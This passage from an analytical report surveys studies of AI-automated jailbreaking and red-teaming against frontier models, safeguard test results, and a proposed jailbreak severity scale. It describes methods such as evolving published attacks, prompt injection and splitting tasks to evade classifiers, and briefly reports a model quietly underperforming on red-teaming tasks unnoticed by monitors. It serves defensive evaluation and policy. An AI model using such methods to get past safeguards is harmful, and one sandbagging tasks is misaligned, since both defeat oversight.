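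Obfuscation that was fixed in advance almost never worked. Against Opus 4.8, an attacker that adapted to the target's answers succeeded about 50 times as often as fixed obfuscation. More than half of the successful searches against the two Fable models needed only the first of three steps.

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, but it did worst in both tests that all three faced. This may be partly because Franco attacked it with a newer model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from a weaker target and how much from a stronger attacker. Fable 5's good results may partly reflect its empty responses, which it gave to 44 per cent of the prompts in those two tests, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a reply, the guided search broke the two models about equally often (9.7 and 10.1 per cent).

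A success rate of 8.5 per cent is far from a universal jailbreak. A novice who needs answers to 30 requests would get two or three on average, which may not be enough to complete any route to harm. The filters and monitoring that a company may add to its product would lower the rates further, and Franco tested the models without them.

### Improving on published attacks

The attackers in these three studies followed methods or strategies that people had designed. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), coding agents designed the methods. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of more than 30 published attack algorithms. For about 100 rounds, it wrote a new variant, tested it and used the result to write the next one. All these algorithms need access to the target's internal calculations, so an attacker can apply them directly only to models whose weights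 are available, such as those anyone can download.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model that works as a classifier. The test used 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm that the agent had not seen. The agent's best algorithm got 32 of them (80 per cent) past the classifier, compared with 19 (48 per cent) for the best published algorithm. The agent's best algorithm came from the second of two independent runs, and the best one from the first run reached 75 per cent. Getting past a classifier is only part of a jailbreak, because the main model still has to answer.

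The 100 per cent result comes from attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The agent had developed its algorithm on three smaller, unrelated models, but the algorithm worked on all 50 test prompts. The best published algorithm reached 82 per cent after automatic tuning. The attack only had to make the model print one particular word.

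The agents relied heavily on the library of published algorithms. In a test of this, the researchers measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the text the attacker wants, so a lower loss is better for the attacker. Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with just one published algorithm, which correspond to probabilities of about 89 and 12 per cent. GPT-5.5's loss was 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with one algorithm.

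This is a steep drop, but Opus 4.6 without the library still did better than the strongest published algorithm with its standard settings, which had a loss of 3.78. The model had internet access and found another published method by itself. Needing earlier work does little to stop attackers, because that work is public.

The agents needed some supervision. The researchers switched target models when progress stalled, told one agent to give up a shortcut that didn't produce a better algorithm, and interrupted another that had started borrowing from a competing agent's solutions. They also found that Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 independently came up with the same algorithmic idea. This supports the worry that people working separately may find the same exploit when they use AI to search for attacks, even if they use different models.

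Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *RedDarwin*, using attacks that need no access to the target's internals. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had an agent based on Kimi K3 revise them, combine them and write new ones. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8 to 47.3 per cent, measured on 50 requests and four targets.

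The researchers then let coding agents choose programs from the whole collection and adapt them to a target model, sending it at most ten messages per request. The Kimi agent succeeded on 100 per cent of 50 new requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 per cent against Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 80 per cent, a novice with 30 requests would get about 24 answers, compared with the two or three in the example based on Franco's results.

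These figures come from a single judge model and count only the answers it gave the top mark. Ma and colleagues found it agreed well with people on a sample. But in most of Franco's tests, the panel of five rejected more than a quarter of the successes a single model had flagged, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from the judging.

A smaller test comes closest to the case of a novice with only a capable model. It used 20 requests and Gemini 3.8 Flash, again with ten messages per request.

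| Programs available to the agent | Kimi agent | Grok agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| The 47 published methods | 10 of 20 | Not reported |
| Published and evolved methods | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Twenty requests are too few to give precise rates, but both agents got past the target several times without a library. The older models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested did not appear to succeed without detailed instructions. The newer agents may know many of the published methods from their training data.

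### A model trained to attack

An attacking model can also improve through training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5.5 as a red-teamer by having it practise against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished their task. The training took about as much computing as the same stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent products.

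GPT-Red specialises mainly in prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a copy of a public competition, the model broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. Part of its lead came from being able to test attacks on the target and revise them before submitting one. The ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

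Training made the most difference on hard tasks. In ten scenarios where the goal was to steal data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but fell behind on the harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. An exam score would not measure this specialised skill, so the curve from the 600 pairs could underestimate a model trained specifically to attack.

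OpenAI, the defender, had the strong attacker first. It keeps GPT-Red internal and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come in the user's own message. Yet RedDarwin's agents got harmful answers from the same model for all 50 of their requests. A model can be very robust to one type of attack and still be easy to break with another. RedDarwin used jailbreaks, while OpenAI's training with GPT-Red's attacks concentrated on prompt injection.

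A low success rate can also mean that the red-teaming model held back. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on red-teaming tasks, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### What counts as inventing an attack

"Inventing" an attack can mean recombining known methods into a better one. It can also mean finding a working attack of a familiar type on a system where nobody had one before. In the most demanding sense, it means finding a new kind of attack, which works for a reason nobody had described.

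There is strong evidence that AI models can make progress by combining existing methods. In *Claudini*, most progress came from merging published algorithms and adjusting their settings. The agents had a few new ideas for getting a search unstuck, but the researchers saw no fundamental novelty, which they attribute partly to their set-up. They regard the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. In RedDarwin, programs that combined two methods beat the better of the two by 10.7 percentage points on average.

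Models also routinely find new instances. Every confirmed jailbreak in Franco's study is one, at least in a weak sense. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to state why a weakness should exist before testing it, and kept the explanation only after at least three confirmations. They targeted the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on three models from Chinese companies. With at most 100 test attacks in each setting, they found 117 weaknesses, which fall into eight families.

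Attacks based on the explanations succeeded in 47.0 per cent of new cases with one attempt per case, compared with 32.8 per cent for the best rival method. However, the rival methods used a different model to search for attacks, so the lead may partly reflect a better attacking model. Repairs based on the explanations also helped defenders, cutting the attack success rate by 41 percentage points in one of the three test sets.

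There is little evidence that models can find new kinds of attack. OpenAI describes one of GPT-Red's discoveries as a "novel class" of attack, and it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that another group discovered the same attack at about the same time, so it was new when GPT-Red found it, but other researchers could find it too.

RedDarwin's agent also wrote ten programs without a specified starting method, though it could consult the whole collection while writing them. These averaged 83 per cent on the four models used during development. On models not used in development, the best three averaged 55 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the three best combinations. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash they averaged 23 per cent, half the rate of the five best published methods. The new programs may therefore have exploited peculiarities of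 the development models more than a general weakness.

| Study | What people supplied | What the attackers produced |
|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | Four methods, attackers that don't refuse | New instances |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Detailed instructions | New instances |
| Franco | Four families of methods, attackers that don't refuse | New instances |
| *Claudini* | More than 30 algorithms, some supervision | Recombinations, a few new components |
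| Ma and colleagues | 47 methods as programs | Recombinations, new programs of uncertain novelty |
| Mao and colleagues | A research procedure | New instances with tested explanations |
| Wallace and colleagues | Practice scenarios and rewards | New instances, possibly one new kind |

### Is recombination enough to undermine a safety argument?

A developer who accepts a risk because attackers would need rare skill is making a claim about how much effort an attack takes. In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, for example, the effort needed to evade safeguards doesn't depend on how original the method is. If the specialist who needed four months spent most of that time trying published methods and adjusting them to the target, an AI model that can do the same removes most of the delay without inventing anything new.

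Human experts wrote the 47 methods, the algorithms and the instructions. But accepting a risk as unlikely depends on how many people have the skill at the time of an attack. Once someone has put that skill into a program that an agent can run and adapt, the number of experts no longer limits the number of attackers.

Recombining known methods is not enough to get past safeguards that the developer has already trained against those methods and their combinations. The developer can then argue that only a new kind of attack would get through, and there is little evidence so far that models can find one without an expert. To make this argument honestly, the developer has to search for recombinations itself, using an attacker at least as strong as those available to outsiders. *Claudini* proposes such a search as the minimum test for any claimed defence.

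A developer can prepare for attacks that recombine published methods, because it has access to the same methods as the attackers, but it can't train against a weakness that nobody has described. If models learn to find such weaknesses, the developer will depend more on noticing attacks early and repairing safeguards quickly.

These experiments mostly measure how well a model itself resists attacks, whereas bug bounties and official tests examine production safeguards with several layers. An attacker can send ten messages per request with little consequence in an experiment, but in a product that also bans suspicious accounts, the failed attempts could get the attacker banned.

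## How hard are the strongest safeguards to get past?

The best evidence that attackers still need skill and effort comes from tests of complete products with their classifiers switched on. AISI's experts have run such tests for several years, timing how long they take to break each product.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Experts broke the older one in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, but took more than seven hours to break the newer one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort, but adds that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

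These times are for two models, and times in other comparisons varied almost as much. The experts took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across the latest models from different companies, it took them between 30 minutes and five hours. A safety case therefore needs a measurement for the specific harm it covers, since a developer may have guarded carefully against biological misuse and little else.

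In a public attack competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training. Panfilov and colleagues found a closer link between ability and resistance, but a developer can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

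### What the tests of Claude Fable 5 allowed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new cybersecurity safeguards, described in the model's *System Card* (2026). A small classifier called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity instead of its text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 takes over on most interfaces. Vetted partners can use the same underlying model without these safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

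Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It plans to repair them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

Most of the testers had to get the model to complete realistic hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic picked tasks that its older models could usually do, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It calls a jailbreak universal if it unlocks most or all cyber tasks, a looser definition than Clymer and colleagues use.

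| Test | Target | What the attacker could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Send several prompts per task, write the system instructions, get help from other models | About 100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | The same | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreak |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Use up to 400 turns per run, go back or start again after a block | 5% of tasks completed |
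| AISI | Fable 5 | Combine manual and automated methods with advice from cyber experts | Answers to single questions within hours, some multi-step attacks after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Build custom software around the model and revise attacks repeatedly | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

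The 100,000 attempts in the public bounty were made against Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, though with the same classifier and a similar probe. They took roughly 1,000 hours in total, or 36 seconds each on average. The total is about six months of full-time work for one person, somewhat more than the four months the specialist spent in the opening example. Both successful jailbreaks were for simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed changes specific to its task.

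This is strong evidence that people find the safeguards hard to beat by hand, but weaker evidence about AI attackers. Participants had no programmatic access to the target, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic switched to paying people by the hour to keep them interested.

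The automated attacker had both of these advantages. It was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, and it could split a task into smaller pieces and try again whenever the safeguards stopped it. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57 per cent against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5 per cent against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5 per cent a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and could have had a harmless purpose.

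The drop from 57 to 5 per cent is the best evidence here for a developer's claim that good safeguards can hold off an AI attacker. But the attacking model was older and weaker than its target. A stronger attacker, such as Mythos 5 itself, might do better, and outsiders will eventually have models of that strength.

AISI's results were also less reassuring than the bounty's. Its experts could not reliably get Fable 5 to finish long tasks, but they were still improving their attack when the model was released. AISI warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the number of hours its experts spent, because they had little time and had to adapt their methods to this kind of task.

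### Did the next Fable models hold up?

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that an updated automated attacker does about as well against it as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and neither found a universal jailbreak nor got a complete exploit from the model alone. In four sessions the testers did produce a working exploit, but only by combining harmless-looking work from Fable 5.1 with work from a less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

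Gray Swan, a security company, also attacked Fable 5.1 with Shade, a model trained on many red-teaming strategies. Shade got useful information for two of 200 chat requests, both of which could have had legitimate purposes. It got no working exploit in 24 tests with vulnerable code.

These results came from the product with its filters. Without them, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7 per cent of harmful single requests, down from 97.1 per cent for its predecessor. Franco, who also tested without the filters, found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. The product can therefore stay about as robust even if the underlying model becomes slightly easier to jailbreak. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a release that keeps the same division between a protected public model and a less restricted one for approved organisations.

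### Computing power and inside information against GPT-5.6

OpenAI relied more heavily on automated search for its GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, enough to keep 1,000 GPUs busy for about a month. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model reproduces known software flaws.

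With blocking switched off, the jailbroken Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. Blocking cut the jailbroken model's success rate to 10.0 per cent, and to zero after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

AISI's experts did much better, finding universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and the model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before release, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones. The Decoder reported that AISI had also found a universal jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5.

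The experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers lack this information, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, though nobody measured how much. Still, the contrast with the month of computing suggests that skill and inside information can help an attacker more than a very large automated search. It doesn't show how well a capable AI attacker would do with the same information.

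### What cheap search finds

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues measured how much an expert adds to a cheap automated search. Their organisation, FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and a program chose 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work.

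The researchers tested these in June and July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. They started with a few requests and dropped combinations that failed. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
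|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Per combination tried, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. But an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software hardly needs the expert if a random search costs $58. The expert's choices worked no better than random ones against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

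The expert's advantage may also be easy to automate. It came largely from using a few effective techniques more often, and the random tests alone showed that those techniques raised the success rate. A program could therefore use the results of one random search to choose better combinations for the next search.

Timm and colleagues propose a minimal standard based on these tests. A model's safeguards should prevent any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting dangerous help. Developers can meet this standard with defences that other companies have already described and deployed. A model that fails it is easy to jailbreak, though one that passes may still be insecure.

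GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large that difference can be. The leaderboard found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 combinations, yet AISI's experts and RedDarwin's agents both jailbroke GPT-5.6. The leaderboard deliberately leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which can be particularly effective against well-protected models but cost much more to run. Its zeros mean that reusing public techniques is no longer enough against the strongest products. That is progress, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who switches to Grok or Gemini, if those models are capable enough for the purpose.

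### Three measures of difficulty

Red-teaming can measure how often attempts succeed, how long it takes to find the first working jailbreak, or how long it takes others to use that jailbreak once someone has found it. A safeguard can do very well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

The success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. The average attempt in the public bounty lasted 36 seconds, while a single run by Anthropic's automated attacker could take 400 turns. The 5 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that one message in twenty gets through.

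The time to the first success also depends on how quickly attackers can try. Suppose each attempt takes 36 seconds and has an independent one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. One person would need 100 hours on average, but 100 people or AI attackers working at once would need about one hour. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some approaches never work, however often anyone repeats them.

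People also have to agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Kovacs reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model and the rest contained only general public information.

The time for everyone afterwards is usually the most important measure for a universal jailbreak. If the first search takes T hours, each of M users then needs c hours to apply the result, and they share the cost of the search equally, the average cost per user is

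T/M + c

Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours, and each of 1,000 users then needs six minutes to apply it. The average time per user is 1.1 hours. If the finder publishes the jailbreak for free, everyone else needs only six minutes. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, the developer should then use six minutes as the evasion time for nearly every novice, even though its red team correctly reported 1,000 hours.

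Making attackers search for a long time protects much better if the attack they find is hard to reuse. The most encouraging part of the Fable results may be that the few successful attacks were mostly specific to one task. Those against Fable 5.1 also needed a lot of manual work. A novice who copied one would still have to do similar work for the next task. An AI attacker could do that work instead, but Anthropic's automated attacker rarely managed it.

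### What a fast repair restores

When a developer blocks a published jailbreak, attackers have to find another, so how hard the search is matters again. As in the earlier example with month-long repairs, the product is exposed for d/(L + d) of the time, where L is the hours needed to find a replacement and d is the hours each jailbreak stays open. The figures below assume that each new search is as hard as the last and that searchers can divide the work perfectly.

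| Search for the next jailbreak | Hours until someone finds it | Exposed if repair takes a day | Exposed if repair takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours of work, one searcher | 7 | 77% | 13% |
| 1,000 hours of work, one searcher | 1,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours of work, 100 searchers | 10 | 71% | 9% |

A safeguard that takes 1,000 hours to break protects well against a single searcher, even if the developer repairs jailbreaks only once a day. Against 100 searchers, or one person running 100 equally good AI attackers, it protects little better than a safeguard that takes seven hours to break. Faster repair helps in every row of the table, as long as the developer notices the jailbreak quickly.

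After a repair, attackers may be able to adapt an attack they already have. Trajectory Labs developed its browser attack on an earlier version of the Fable safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic released. Five days is a useful delay, but a developer who assumes that every repair will hold for another 1,000 hours could be far too optimistic. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests the same.

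A fix for a known jailbreak can also be incomplete. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after one jailbreak led to US export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". If exactly 1 per cent of attempts still got through, an attacker working at the bounty's pace would succeed about once an hour. To prevent this, the developer would have to ban the account well within the first hour and stop its owner from opening another.

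## How should a jailbreak be rated when an AI could rediscover it?

Anthropic trained that classifier to settle a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak was. At the time, developers and governments had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted a scale, but parts of it measure difficulty by how much work a person would have to do.

### The dispute over Fable 5

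Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials.

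On Friday, 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The fear was reasonable. Anthropic itself considers the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities, and Amazon's researchers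 had partly bypassed the safeguards within three days of the release. Officials who had just learned of this could not know how much more the technique might unlock.

Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company argued that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, developers could hardly release anything new. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she thought the official reaction went far beyond what the report justified.

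Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a fact Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

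Anthropic still trained the new classifier to block the technique, although this meant flagging more harmless coding and debugging requests. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

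### Why Anthropic thought the jailbreak was acceptable

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, which is the "negligible uplift" ground for accepting a risk. Anthropic did not argue that few people would find the technique, so the argument is no weaker if an AI attacker rediscovers it.

However, Anthropic's comparison covered only the results Amazon's researchers had already obtained. It showed that weaker models could produce them, but not that the technique would fail on a task that only Mythos 5 can do. The government was worried about what a way past the safeguards might lead to. The best evidence on that question came from the red-teaming before release, in which testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

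Anthropic relies on difficulty to prevent universal jailbreaks. Its statement describes a strategy of making them "very expensive to produce" and monitoring for any successful attacks, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days for that monitoring. Anthropic's reason for dismissing Amazon's jailbreak was good and didn't depend on attackers' skill, but its case for releasing Fable 5 still depended partly on how much effort a worse jailbreak would take.

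### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak. The rating starts from scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Public tools do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts |
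| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

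Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if it helps people who are already good at hacking. The gain is lower if most of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the right ones. A jailbreak is easy to weaponize if it works for people who are bad at prompting language models.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, regardless of its other qualities. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the underlying quantities, so the method resembles the formula for expected harm, N × p × q × H.

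The rater may then use judgment to raise the level but not to lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. This rule keeps a company from calculating an alarming score and then justifying a lower one. It gives less protection against scoring an axis too low.

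If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get CJS-0, even though it is very easy to find and use, because the rating stops once the rater finds no capability gain.

### One jailbreak, two ratings

Suppose a model can find software flaws that no other available model can. A specialist at a testing company spends four months finding a universal jailbreak for it. Using the jailbreak takes skilled prompting and many retries for each new target. The specialist reports the jailbreak only to the developer.

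If humans are the only ones searching for jailbreaks, the technique scores high on capability gain and breadth, low on ease of weaponization and zero on discoverability. The zero is reasonable because another specialist would probably need months to find it.

Now suppose a public model can find the jailbreak in a day and handle the prompting and retries, although it can't find the software flaws itself. The jailbreak is as powerful as before, but attackers no longer need much skill to find or use it. The last column of the table shows what happens when a later public model can also find the flaws.

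| Axis | Only people search | A public model finds the jailbreak in a day | A later public model finds the flaws without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero, so the rating is CJS-0 |
| Breadth | High | High | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full or zero, depending on the reading | Not needed |

The rater could score ease of weaponization by assuming that attackers use AI. Anthropic asks how much *human* effort an attack takes, and it takes very little if a second model does the prompting. But a rater who tries the jailbreak by hand would still give it a low score for ease.

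Discoverability is harder to score because the draft's wording supports two answers. A technique gets zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. A jailbreak that the reporter keeps confidential but a public model can find in a day fits both descriptions, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding it with the model.

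In explaining capability gain, Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, which lowers the rating. It doesn't mention them under discoverability, where they would raise it. A rater who follows the text closely could therefore lower a jailbreak's rating because of what public models can already do, without considering whether those models could find the jailbreak. Anthropic could correct this by using its judgment to raise the rating, since its list of reasons is not exhaustive, but it isn't required to.

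Raters could score discoverability by the cost of finding the jailbreak by any means, including a machine search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) already ranks models' safeguards this way.

### How long secrecy lasts

A confidential report gives the developer time to repair the safeguard before anyone else finds the jailbreak. Suppose one other party is searching for it, with the same chance of success every hour. A human specialist needs 120 days on average and a model needs one day. If the repair takes t days and the search takes m days on average, the chance that the searcher finds the jailbreak before the repair is finished is 1 − e^(−t/m).

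| Time to repair | Chance that a specialist finds it first | Chance that a model finds it first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22% | Practically 100% |
| 7 days | 6% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0.8% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 0.03% | 4% |

If a repair takes a week, secrecy usually keeps the specialist from finding the jailbreak before it is fixed, but almost never the model. A fair score for discoverability therefore depends on how quickly the developer can fix the jailbreak, which the four axes don't measure. Anthropic lists the lack of a near-term fix only as a possible reason to raise the level afterwards.

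The rating can also affect how quickly a jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, and it promises to start deploying protections immediately for the most severe class. If a confidential jailbreak gets a lower rating because it scores zero on discoverability, the company may take longer to fix it, giving an AI attacker more time to find it.

### When the capability gain disappears

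Better public models can also make a jailbreak less serious. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In three examples, somebody jailbreaks a model and uses it to find the flaw. Two are set at that time, when no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak gets a more severe rating. The third is set in the present. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0.

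Anthropic applies similar reasoning to what Fable 5 may do. It classes searching for flaws as "high-risk dual use" if other widely available models can't easily find them, and as low-risk if other models already can. High-risk dual use covers work that helps both defenders and attackers but has a high potential for harm. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, likewise notes that today's advanced capabilities may become commonplace defensive practice.

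However, a capability gain of zero can be good or bad news. It was good news with Log4Shell, because defenders had learned to detect the flaw. If the gain disappears because any public model can now break into hospitals, the jailbreak no longer matters much, but hospitals are in more danger than before. The scale measures only what a particular jailbreak adds, so its ratings can fall while the total risk rises.

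The comparison can also become circular. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and attackers can jailbreak both. Each company could say that its jailbreak adds nothing because the other company's model offers the same help. To avoid this, raters should compare a jailbroken model only with other models that have not been jailbroken. Anthropic made this kind of comparison for the flaws in Amazon's report when it said other models found them without a bypass.

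### Which effect is stronger?

The rating should depend most on whether public models can find the jailbreak before they can do the dangerous task themselves. If they can do the task first, rediscovering the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. If they can find the jailbreak first, it becomes more dangerous and stays so until the developer fixes it or public models can do the task.

Weaker models sometimes jailbroke stronger ones in red-teaming tests by Panfilov and colleagues and by Franco. This suggests that public models will often be able to find a jailbreak before they reach the target's level. But Anthropic's automated attacker rarely succeeded against Fable 5 with its classifiers on, so public models may need to get much closer to the target's level to find a useful jailbreak when safeguards are strong.

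The two effects can also occur together. In the example with a one-week repair, switching from a human specialist to a model raises the chance of rediscovery about 18-fold, from 5.7 to 99.9 per cent. If the public model can also do most of the dangerous task, and this cuts the harm that the jailbreak adds by nine-tenths, the expected harm from the jailbreak is still about 1.8 times what it was. The added harm would have to fall by more than 94 per cent to offset the higher chance of rediscovery.

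The risk from a jailbreak of any one model should eventually fall, because the chance of rediscovery can't rise above 100 per cent, while the capability gain can fall to zero as public models catch up. But developers keep releasing more capable models, and each release can create a new gap between what the safeguards hold back and what public models can do. A frontier developer therefore can't rely on old jailbreaks becoming harmless, and has to protect its newest model during the months when a jailbreak would provide the largest capability gain.

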